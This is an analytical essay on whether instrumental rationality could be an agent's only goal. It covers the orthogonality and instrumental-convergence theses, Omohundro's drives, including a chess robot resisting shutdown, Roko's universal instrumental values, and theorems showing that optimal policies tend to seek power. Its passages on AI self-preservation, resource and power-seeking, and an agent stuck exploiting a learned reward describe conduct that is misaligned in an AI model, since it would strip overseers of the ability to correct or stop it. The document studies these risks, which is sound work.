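# Pure instrumental rationality as a goal, and whether optimal agents would come to share human values

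## What is instrumental rationality, and what would it mean to make it a goal?

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to one's ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) attributes it to anyone who "adopts suitable means to her ends", and counts it as an indispensable part of practical rationality, which concerns action. The ends can be anything. Immanuel Kant's examples were a doctor who intends to heal a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill one. Either would be irrational in the same way if he refused to take a step he believed necessary to his end.

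An agent's goals normally come from something other than its skill at reaching them, such as appetite, upbringing, an employer or, for a machine, its designers. Could an agent instead have that skill as its only goal? If so, what would it do at its best, and would its conduct resemble what humans value? A related idea is to copy human reasoning and remove whatever does not help in reaching goals. The result may be a rational agent that takes less effort to build than one designed from scratch.

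### Means and ends

The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* opens with someone who wants chocolate. A supermarket a mile away has some, and she can drive there if she gets into her car. To get in, she has to open the door, and for that she needs her keys, so she puts them in her pocket. Then she hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, so she takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza.

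A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps reach another goal. The chocolate is roughly a terminal goal here, and the keys are an instrumental one, which is why the wish for them vanished with the news. Ordinary speech blurs the difference by using "want" for both, as in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin." But a person who came to believe that penicillin would kill her sister would fight to keep it away from her.

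Both definitions apply to machines whether or not they have inner lives. Salib (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that talk of an AI's goals and fears can be purely metaphorical, since a system that can carry out complex plans to maximise some objective will act as if it had goals and fears.

### A decision small enough to compute

An outcome's utility is a number for how desirable it is. In the sister's case, it could be 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility gives the penicillin.

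Most goals take more than one step. For these, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, use a model with the name Markov decision process. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. It also has a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step, and a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, by which one multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it can meet. Its value from a starting state s, in the standard definition that *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives, is

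V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over everything that chance might do. An optimal policy is one that scores at least as well as any other, from every state.

If the penicillin is instead in a pharmacy, the agent has two choices at home. It can wait, which leaves the patient with her 0.3 chance of recovery and ends the episode, or it can fetch the drug, which takes one step and earns no reward. Once it has the drug, it can give it to the patient or withhold it. Recovery earns a reward of 1, and the delay doesn't harm the patient. With two choices in each of two states, the agent has four possible policies.

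| At home | With the drug in hand | Value from home, γ = 0.9 | Value from home, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Give | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Fetch | Withhold | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Wait | Give | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wait | Withhold | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A patient agent, with γ = 0.9, should fetch the drug and give it. An impatient agent, with γ below 1/3 (where 0.9γ equals 0.3), should wait. Even the impatient agent should give the drug if it already has it, so the policy "wait, withhold" is not optimal, although it ties for best when the agent starts at home.

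Having the drug earns no reward in itself, but an agent that has it can expect a reward of 0.9 because the drug makes recovery likely. If the agent learned that the pharmacy had sold it chalk, its expected reward would drop to 0.3, even though the reward function hadn't changed. So the reward function contains only the terminal goals, and instrumental goals arise from the probabilities that connect actions to rewards. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* therefore treats instrumental value as a shortcut in computing plans, which a planner should drop where it fails. For example, someone who wants a car door open so they can get in wouldn't rip the door off.

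Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI, treats the same distinction as a difference of type, with instrumental strategies as features of policies and terminal values as features of utility functions. Making instrumental rationality a goal means taking a feature of policies and putting it in the utility function. That may be possible, but it needs an argument.

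### Two theses about goals and intelligence

If we reverse the rewards, so that the patient's death earns 1, the same model describes Kant's poisoner. His best policy is no harder to calculate than before: he should wait at home, and withhold the drug if he has it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), stated this independence in general form as the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence and final goals (his term for terminal goals) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means something close to instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be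 stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, and some combinations may be far easier to build than others. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) examines several objections to the thesis, including one based on moral realism.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

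Bostrom credits the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems will

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
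- clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions;
- approximate rational economic behaviour;
- protect their utility functions from modification, and their means of measuring utility from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro's favourite illustration is a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't play chess while it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he predicted that without careful design the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

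Bostrom thinks "drive" is an unhelpful word for this because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns for good instrumental reasons, without any drive to file them. Arbital adds that a strategy is convergent only if it includes the *best* available policy for most goals, so being helpful is not enough. A $20,000 plane ticket gets a traveller to San Francisco, but so does a $400 one, which leaves more money for everything else. "Gather resources" meets this condition more plausibly than "gather resources with a pickaxe".

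### Optimal agents and bounded ones

We found an optimal policy in the table above by listing all four candidates. With two actions in each of thirty states, there are more than a billion candidates, and the real world has far more than thirty states, so no physical agent could choose a policy by checking every one.

Herbert Simon, who worked on both human decision-making and early AI, objected on similar grounds to economists who assumed that people choose with perfect rationality. The chapter *Herbert Simon* in *This Could Be Important* recounts that he used the term "bounded rationality" for how people decide with limited time and information, and from a particular place in an organisation. In the sense that applies to machines as well as people, a boundedly rational agent does as well as possible with limited time, memory and computation.

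These limits change what it makes sense for an agent to do. The usual argument that rational agents must maximise expected utility is that any other agent wastes resources or lets others exploit it. In Omohundro's example, a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever ending up better off by her own standards. Bostrom replies that an agent which does not expect to meet clever bookmakers may lose little by leaving some incoherence in its beliefs, and may save effort. An agent can even do better by thinking less. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

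Human habits and rules of thumb raise the same difficulty. An optimal agent would have no use for most of them, but for an agent with limited time, a given habit might be wasteful or a sensible way to save time, and it is hard to tell which by examining it.

### An agent with no other ends

Simon also held that reason is "wholly instrumental" and "cannot tell us where to go", in a passage from *Reason in Human Affairs* quoted by the reviewer Boris Smus. David Hume had made a similar point in 1739–40, when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. If they are right, an agent with perfect instrumental rationality and nothing else would have no goals.

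Removing the rewards from the pharmacy example shows how peculiar such a goal would be. Every policy then has a value of 0, so all four are equally good and, by the definition, optimal. The agent has no reason to fetch the drug, stay at home or do anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel result for reasons. If the only truth about practical reasons is that they pass from ends to the means that serve them, then without a reason for some end, "there is nothing to be transmitted".

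Making instrumental rationality an agent's only goal would not give the agent any state of the world to bring about. Instrumental rationality means serving one's goals well, so the agent's only goal would be to serve that same goal well.

Another argument is based on Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Adding another premise does not help, because the tortoise refuses to use that one too. Likewise, a person who fails to take the means to her ends gains nothing by adopting "be instrumentally rational" as another end, since she will fail to take the means to that end too. This seems right, but it concerns someone who lacks the skill of taking the means to her ends, and leaves open whether an agent that already has the skill could also aim at it. Some proposals for valuing means for their own sake try to say what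 such an aim would involve.

### Three separate claims

The idea of pure instrumental rationality as a goal invites three claims that people can easily run together.

Making instrumental rationality an agent's only goal assumes, among other things, that someone can write down an objective that the agent maximises by being good at reaching goals in general. Since the agent has no other goals, the objective must refer to something besides its actual goals, such as goals it might have had or how much it influences what happens.

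Another claim is that the optimal policy for this objective would resemble human values. The orthogonality thesis does not refute this. It allows for a brilliant agent that cares only about the digits of pi, but the claim is about the optimal policy for one particular goal, pure instrumental rationality, if anyone can specify it. Omohundro's list is some initial evidence against the claim, since self-protection and the accumulation of resources cover only part of what people care about, and not the part they most admire. Similar behavior also might not reflect similar values. An optimal agent would seek information wherever it was useful, while humans, as Arbital observes, have a separate drive of curiosity. The two could behave alike for a long time before reaching a question whose answer was of no use to anybody.

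The remaining claim is that a simplified emulation, a working copy of human reasoning without the parts irrelevant to reaching goals, takes fewer resources to build than a rational agent designed from scratch. The essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* makes a related claim that "purified" economic agents, with fewer of the random deviations that mental disorders and similar causes produce in people, are more likely to matter economically than exact brain emulations, which look excessively difficult to build. Because the essay compares these agents with exact emulations, the claim about designing from scratch needs separate evidence.

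If nobody can specify the goal, its optimal policy is undefined, so nobody can ask whether that policy would resemble human values. Engineers could still build a simplified emulation and give it goals, but they would need to decide which parts of human reasoning are irrelevant, and that depends on the goals. For example, an ear for harmony helps a lot with composing but not with accountancy. A specification of goal-reaching in general would give them a standard for what to cut.

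Whether an optimal agent would share human values also matters to those engineers. If it would, then some of what they were about to remove as sentiment is useful. The reverse inference, from a successful emulation to the optimal agent, is weaker. *A case for AI alignment being difficult* argues that capability and human values tend to go together among minds close to the human design. It gives the example of people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but do not mind it and tend to be worse at solving problems as a result. The same essay grants that designs far from the human one may be more capable and share none of those values. An optimal agent's design could be very far from the human one.

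## Can an agent value means without valuing any end?

In 2007 and 2008, two writers on the future of AI proposed goals made up entirely of things that agents normally want as means. The idea of an agent that cares only about means sounds confused, because someone who wants her car keys only to go and buy chocolate has no use for them once she stops wanting chocolate. However, philosophers still disagree about why it is rational to take a means at all.

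### Why take the means?

Almost everyone agrees that people ought to take the means to their ends. The usual dispute is whether practical reason requires anything more, such as morality or prudence. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asked instead why people ought to take the means to their ends at all. She concluded that this can be a requirement only if there are also ends that people are required to have.

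Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, reconstructs Korsgaard's reasoning. A woman decides to learn the cello. If her decision is only a fact about what she is going to try to do, it gives her no reason to practise, just as a habit of biting her nails gives her no reason to bite them. The decision gives her a reason only if she treats her willing the end as counting in its favour, so that willing it "in a sense makes it good". Someone who treats her will this way is making laws for herself, and for Kant that capacity is also the source of morality. On Korsgaard's view, then, anyone who reasons from ends to means has already accepted what morality rests on.

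If this were right, an agent with perfect instrumental rationality would have to be moral, which would strongly suggest that it shares human values. Kong thinks it is wrong, and uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who has adopted the end of killing someone. On Korsgaard's account, the Mafioso wills his plan as a law for everyone, so he has to give it up. Kong replies that the standards for choosing means are separate from moral ones. They concern whether the Mafioso understands what causes what, and whether his plan will work.

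The pharmacy example supports Kong. The agent in it only had to multiply probabilities by rewards, and reversing the rewards made the calculation no harder. Korsgaard could answer that such an agent only behaves as if it had ends and does not will anything. But then her argument would have no bearing on how an optimal agent behaves.

Philosophers who follow Hume say that reasons start from desires, and that a desire needs no further justification. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, splits this position into two claims. The first, "pure instrumentalism", is that anyone who has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means to it. The second is that reasons originate in what an agent desires or, more broadly, cares about.

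Hubin also shows why an end must be described fully. Suppose a man wants the respect of his estranged brother, and a surgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. If the man sees no reason at all to accept, that is consistent with pure instrumentalism, because he wanted respect that he had earned, so his end included how it came about. Similarly, if a woman loves driving for its own sake, driving is one of her ends, even though other people drive only to get somewhere.

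Critics complain that the Humean view explains how reasons pass from ends to means, but never where those reasons come from. They say this leaves the view with "its feet firmly planted in the air", as Hubin (2001) puts it in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*. Hubin thinks the complaint misunderstands the theory's purpose.

James Dreier gave another reply on the Humean side. *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational* (Jollimore 2005) quotes his rule, which is roughly that if you desire something and believe an action will get it for you, you ought to take that action. Dreier applied Lewis Carroll's tortoise to practical reasoning to show that the rule's authority can't come from a desire to follow it. Moral rules are different, because a person can reason about what to do without accepting any of them. A Humean can therefore accept this one requirement and still deny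 that anyone is required to have particular ends.

I find Dreier's position easier to accept than Korsgaard's, but it doesn't help an agent that has no desires. The rule applies only to an agent that desires something, so one with no desires can obey it without doing anything.

### A goal that any conduct would satisfy

An agent that has ends could comply with instrumental rationality almost as easily as one that has none. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, imagines wanting to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and finding that the only way to get one is to steal it. Under the rule "take the means to your ends", he ought to steal the ring. A more reasonable rule lets him either take the means or give up the end. But an agent could satisfy that rule completely by giving up every end it has.

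Finlay denies that reason makes any such demand. He argues that a rule can guide people only if they are able to break it, and he can't find a clear case of anyone breaking this one. Suppose a smoker resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. In Finlay's view, the smoker has dropped the resolution by the time he lights up, although he may still wish he had kept it. The argument covers only means that the agent believes are necessary. Finlay grants in a footnote that it may be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one without good reason. An optimal policy involves choosing better means over worse ones, so an agent can still do that well or badly.

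Hubin gives the example of the king in *The Little Prince*, who insists on obedience and so commands only what is going to happen anyway. When the little prince asks him to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and promises to do so at about twenty to eight that evening. An agent whose only aim was to succeed at its goals, and which was free to choose them, could likewise adopt the goal that everything should happen just as it was going to happen, and it would never fail.

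The same emptiness appears if an observer infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Some economists have held that preferring A to B just means choosing A over B. On that definition nobody can fail to maximise utility, not even the woman who drives in circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Hubin compares such cases to a man at a spa who pays a dollar to move from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, another to move to the pool, and a third to return to the Jacuzzi. He has spent three dollars to end up where he started, and nobody thinks him irrational, because he wanted some time in each. His behaviour alone does not distinguish him from someone with circular preferences.

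Hubin concludes that economists should give up this definition of preference, and that instrumental rationality doesn't depend on it. The lesson for anyone designing the agent is that something other than its behavior has to determine its goals.

### Turning means into ends

A blogger who wrote under the name Roko proposed "universal instrumental values", meaning that an agent should adopt as its terminal goals whatever nearly all agents would want as means. Creativity was one of his candidates. He thought this approach was more objective than the usual lists of good things, such as life, health, happiness and knowledge, because it did not depend on being human. Several readers thought the idea was much the same as Omohundro's list of drives, although Omohundro was predicting what AI systems would do and Roko was recommending it.

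Roko said he wanted to formalise transhumanism, the philosophy that favours using technology to go beyond human limits. He didn't want anyone to build the idea into a powerful AI, because he thought a brand new philosophical idea would be far too dangerous for that. He thought people should encode the values they already had instead.

Richard Hollerith's version, which he named "goal system zero", was more definite. An agent with this goal system does two things. It makes the process that pursues goals more secure and robust, which Hollerith thought would probably involve vast computing power and machines leaving Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. It also improves the model of reality available to that process, mainly through physics and cosmology. Both activities would help with almost any goal, and neither mentions one. (The philosopher Nick Land later defended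 a related idea, that intelligence should pursue its own growth.)

The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to doubt that an agent could have such goals. Someone could write a reward function that rewards secure computers and accurate physics, and an agent could maximise it. But the agent would then want these things for their own sake, which makes them terminal goals by definition. So the agent that Roko and Hollerith described does value ends, and those ends are things that other agents want only as means.

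### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 22 August 2008, in a post that readers discussed again in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*. He first objected to the word "universal". Whatever a green button does, there could be a mind whose utility function is just "don't press the green button", so no action appeals to every possible mind. This objection is correct but weak, as Yudkowsky knew. If Roko assigned a weight to each possible mind, he could probably find buttons that a large majority would press, such as one that gave them free energy. He would then have to defend the weights and his way of dividing actions into kinds.

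Yudkowsky next argued that Roko's rule would have an agent act without a purpose. People drive for many reasons, such as buying chocolate or attending a dinner party. If driving is useful for nearly everything, then by Roko's rule an agent should want to drive, and it will drive around without any destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had thought of creativity rather than driving because creativity already appealed to him, and that Roko had no fixed procedure for telling which candidates counted.

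Roko could have answered that driving a car fails Arbital's test for a convergent strategy, just as "gather resources with a pickaxe" does. That answer is only partial, because "be able to travel" passes the test, or comes close, and an agent that valued travel for its own sake would fly starships around even with nowhere to go.

Yudkowsky also accused Roko of counting the same utility twice. The pharmacy example shows what this means. Having the drug is worth 0.9 to the agent there, entirely because of what the drug can do for the patient. Suppose the agent can now keep the drug for as long as it likes, still without harming the patient by the delay, and earns a bonus of b for each step that it does so. With γ = 0.9, keeping the drug forever is worth

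b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b

and giving it to the patient is worth 0.9. If b is above 0.09, the agent never gives the patient the drug. So a bonus of only a tenth of what the drug was worth as a means is enough to defeat the purpose of having it. With γ = 0.99, a hundredth is enough.

Yudkowsky's last argument was against Roko's claim to objectivity. Once someone has fixed the weights and categories, "How many agents would do this?" has a single correct answer, but so do "How much health is there in this region?" and "Is 91 a prime number?" Yudkowsky had invented a species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. They would care a great deal that 91 is 7 × 13. Humans don't, and an agent that wants only paperclips won't care how many other agents find travel useful. A subgoal's popularity moves an agent only if the agent already values that kind of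 popularity. Roko was judging his new values by values he already had, and he hadn't noticed because he never questioned them.

This removes the advantage that Roko claimed for universal instrumental values, but it does not show that they are wrong, since Yudkowsky's own values also depend on a framework, as he readily admitted. After long thought, Roko came to agree that finding universality compelling is itself a preference that someone could reject. He still thought one could probably pick out some values as specially "canonical", but added, "quite frankly, who cares?"

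### Power for whom?

One reader offered a harsher example than driving. Most agents would find it useful to destroy all other agents that might have different goals, so Roko's rule would make this right. Another reader objected that animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species, because war takes a lot of resources and they have better things to do. That is a fair point about animals, but it makes the wrongness of killing everyone depend on the resources required, so the objection wouldn't apply to an agent strong enough to do it with few resources.

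Carl Shulman had raised a related problem on Roko's blog. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants agents of its own type to become more capable, but not agents in general, and might prefer all agents to be weaker if that helped its cause. Roko answered that he had been ambiguous, and had meant that a very large set of agents, each considered in isolation, would arrive at the same view of what to do.

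An example in *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks* with two switches, A and B, shows why the words "in isolation" matter. If nobody flips A, the world's happiness is +1 if B is left alone and −1 if B is flipped. Flipping A changes these numbers to +3 and −3. So A affects the size of the outcome, and B determines its sign. A happiness maximiser in control of B always leaves it alone, and a minimiser always flips it.

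| Who sets A | Who sets B | Result if A is left alone | Result if A is flipped | Best choice for whoever sets A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Maximiser | +1 | +3 | Flip |
| Minimiser | Minimiser | −1 | −3 | Flip |
| Maximiser | Minimiser | −1 | −3 | Leave alone |
| Minimiser | Maximiser | +1 | +3 | Leave alone |

The two agents have opposite goals, but each wants A flipped when it controls both switches and left alone when the other agent controls B. Each wants power for itself, which gives them nothing to cooperate on. An agent that adopted "flip A" as a terminal goal would flip it regardless of who controlled B.

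So the claim that many agents share instrumental goals is defensible as Roko clarifies it, but in that form it provides little basis for morality. Two people who each want the last seat on a plane share a goal in this sense, even though only one of them can have it.

### How little it takes to go wrong

An agent that valued means can fail badly to do what people want, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. This can happen even though people value useful things because they lead to good outcomes, so an agent that collected those things might be expected to produce the outcomes too.

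The model has three states. In the common state, the agent gets no reward. It can try to leave, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε, so it spends a long time there. When it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it gets a reward of −1 at each step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The agent's score is its average reward per step over the long run.

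With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99. The average is 99/102, or about 0.97 per step, the best any policy can do. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step.

But the instrumental goal is a valuable state, because an agent that has reached it has already finished the long wait. Its value relative to the common state is about 97, which is the expected 100 steps of waiting multiplied by the average reward of 0.97 per step. The terminal goal has a value of about 99.

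Suppose the designer of a reward function slightly confuses reward with value, so that the agent's reward in each state is 97% the true reward and 3% the value.

- At the instrumental goal, the agent now earns 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9 on every step that it stays.
- For a full round, it earns about 102 over 102 steps, or about 1.0 per step.

The agent does better by its own reward if it stays at the instrumental goal forever, but this gives it the lowest possible score on the true reward. At 1%, the agent would still have gone on to the terminal goal. With these numbers, its behavior changes at just over 2%.

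Marklund and colleagues prove the general result that, for any degree of confusion above zero, the best policy for the confused reward gets the worst possible true score if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They trace this to two features of the environment. High-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can occupy some states with high value but low reward as often as it likes.

Their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real settings. But both features look common to me. Many of the things people most want, such as a cure or a finished cathedral, are rare, while an agent can keep accumulating money or improving its security for as long as it exists. Goal system zero consists of two activities that can continue in this way.

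The confusion can also arise unintentionally. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common way to train AI systems is to have people choose between short stretches of behaviour and infer a reward function from their choices, assuming they choose whichever stretch contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues show that this method can go wrong if people also consider where each stretch leads. When the choices are between single steps and there is unlimited data, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so whatever people value as a means is rewarded as an end.

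Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This is an example of the three-state model, since the agent could finish the level only once but could stay on the ladder indefinitely.

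In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward means safely, by adding rewards for progress that leave an agent's preferences among policies unchanged. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus when it reaches a useful state and loses it when it leaves, with a penalty for staying. Over the whole future, these additions add up to the same total whatever the agent does. This can make learning much faster. But it works because the means have no effect on what the agent ends up preferring, which is the opposite of what Roko wanted.

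None of this would be a loss by the standards of an agent that had only universal instrumental values, because the agent would have no further goal, such as curing a patient or finishing a level. The result matters to anyone who hoped that such an agent would serve human ends as a by-product.

### Subgoals with no goal above them

Roko wanted to promote subgoals to terminal goals. In January 2025 the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell instead suggested dropping the terminal goals and keeping the subgoals, with each one pursued in a way that respects other plans.

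This idea is attractive because subgoals normally come with restrictions. A woman fetching penicillin for her sister could save a minute by driving through the pharmacy's front window, but she needs the car to get home. If having penicillin were her terminal goal, she would have no reason to care about the car once she had the drug. An agent that kept such restrictions, but had no final goal like helping the sister, would fetch what someone asked for and leave everything else usable for whatever came next.

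This avoids several problems with universal instrumental values. The agent would not drive around aimlessly, because fetching the penicillin is a task that ends. It would have a strong reason not to destroy other agents, since that would ruin their plans. It might also avoid getting stuck on the ladder, but only if it knew that climbing was part of a plan to get the key. Without that knowledge, "get to the top of the ladder" and "stay at the top of the ladder" could look equally good to the agent.

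That exception shows the difficulty, because the agent can't respect other plans without knowing which plans they are. If they are the plans of actual people, such as the woman and her sister, then there are terminal goals after all, and they belong to the people the agent serves. This may be a sensible way to build a machine, but the agent is then using its instrumental rationality for human ends, and any resemblance to human values comes from the humans.

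Or the agent could respect plans in general, including those nobody has made yet. Then Roko's problem returns, because plans conflict. If a maximiser controls switch B, flipping A helps the maximiser's plan and hurts the minimiser's, and leaving A alone does the reverse, so no choice respects both. The agent would need to weigh one plan against the other, and its builder would have to choose the weights using her own values.

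Yudkowsky's argument about frameworks is weaker here than it was against Roko, since a design for a safer machine doesn't need to be objectively right. But the agent still has an end. If it respects other plans for no further purpose, then respecting them is its terminal goal. This goal is unusual because it refers to other goals, and it is more promising than the empty goal of serving itself well because it can rank one policy above another. To specify the ranking, someone has to list the plans that count and give each a weight.

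## Can the goal be written as average success over many possible goals?

Someone who wants an agent to be good at reaching goals in general could list the goals that count, give each one a weight, and score the agent on its weighted average success. This weighted list is a goal distribution. Some policies score higher than others, so the objective isn't empty in the way that "serve your own goal well" is. But what the agent should do depends heavily on whether it ever finds out which goal it has.

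### An agent that never learns its goal

Suppose the agent must settle on one policy π and follow it whatever its goal turns out to be. Each possible goal is a reward function R, and V_R(π) is the value of the policy when the rewards come from R. The agent looks for the policy with the highest

E[V_R(π)]

where E is the average over the goal distribution. An average of sums is a sum of averages. So the agent would get the same number if it first averaged all the goals into one reward function and then added up the rewards from that. It therefore behaves exactly as if it had a single fixed reward function, in which each state earns the average of what the various goals would pay for it. That is an ordinary terminal goal.

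In the pharmacy example, suppose the agent is equally likely to turn out to be Kant's doctor, who earns 1 if the patient recovers, or his poisoner, who earns 1 if the patient dies. The average reward is 0.5 for either outcome, so the agent has no preference between them. It waits at home because fetching the drug would only delay its 0.5.

If the weights are 0.6 for the doctor and 0.4 for the poisoner, recovery earns 0.6 and death earns 0.4. With γ = 0.9, fetching the drug and giving it is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 0.52, against 0.46 for waiting. So the agent does just what a doctor would do, and including the poisoner's goal doesn't change its behavior, which hardly amounts to skill at reaching goals in general.

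### An agent that learns its goal in time

Things change if somebody tells the agent its goal while it can still act on it. The agent has to position itself without knowing the goal, but it can choose the rest of its policy afterwards. It should then look for the position with the highest

E[max V_R(π)]

where "max" picks the best remaining policy for each goal separately. Suppose the news arrives just after the agent has either waited or fetched the drug. Waiting leaves nothing more to decide, so a doctor scores 0.3 and a poisoner 0.7, which averages 0.5. With the drug in hand, a doctor gives it and scores 0.81, while a poisoner withholds it and scores 0.63, which averages 0.72. The agent should fetch the drug, although it doesn't know whether it will want to use it, and although a poisoner who had known his goal from the start would have stayed at home.

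The two expressions differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after it learns the goal. Learning the goal can't lower the best available score, since the agent can ignore what it learns. It raises the score when different goals require different actions and the agent has kept those actions available.

### The definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the average best value into a measure of power. They started from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and defined the POWER of a state s as

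POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for goal R, starting from s with discount factor γ. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot change. The remaining total can grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because rewards far in the future count for more, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ scales it back to a reward per step. An agent certain to earn 1 at every future step has a POWER of exactly 1. E averages over the goal distribution, so calculating a state's POWER requires specifying one.

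The formula assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal, which can give odd results. Under some policy, you would choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version, which uses the policy the agent would actually come up with for each goal instead of the best one.

Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an enormous number. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random averages 1/2. An agent that has learned how to reach the three easy final states averages 3/4, and one that has learned the whole environment averages 5/6.

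This version comes closer than plain POWER to measuring instrumental rationality as a skill, because it scores how the agent turns goals into policies. The agent can raise its score by learning as well as by moving somewhere with better prospects. If its policy doesn't depend on the goal, it earns only the average reward, just as it does when it never learns the goal.

### Left or right

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to one final state, where the agent stays for good, and right leads to a choice of two. A goal assigns each final state a reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each reward independent of the others.

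The final state on the left has an average reward of 1/2. On the right, the agent will take the better of two final states. The chance that both rewards fall below a number x is x², so the chance that the better one exceeds x is 1 − x². Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. So an agent that will learn its goal after turning should turn right, while one that will never learn it has no reason to prefer either side.

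Right is also optimal for 2/3 of the possible goals. Each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them are on the right.

These figures agree in this example, but they need not agree in others. The position from which an agent can expect to achieve the most, averaged over its goals, may not be the best one to go to for most of those goals. Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with 2/3, yet the action leading to the state with less POWER is optimal for two thirds of the goals. Similarly, a traveller can reach more cities from a large hub, but most travellers would do better with a direct flight. An agent that maximised POWER would sometimes choose an action that is a mistake for most of the goals on its list.

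### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues' main theorem generalises the left-right example. It concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over the long run, the limit as γ approaches 1. Such an agent eventually settles into a pattern, like staying in one state or going round a loop. The theorem compares two sets of patterns that the agent could reach from its current state, one large and one small. It has two conditions.

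- The large set contains a copy of the small one. By swapping the labels of some pairs of states, one can turn every pattern in the small set into a pattern in the large set.
- The patterns in these two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

Then, for most goal distributions, the large set is at least as likely as the small set to contain an optimal pattern. If the large set also contains another pattern that could be uniquely best, it is false that the small set is at least as likely as the large set to contain an optimal pattern for most goal distributions.

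"Most" is used in a special sense here. It means that if you take any goal distribution and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the large set as favour the small one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying alive is best in the other four.

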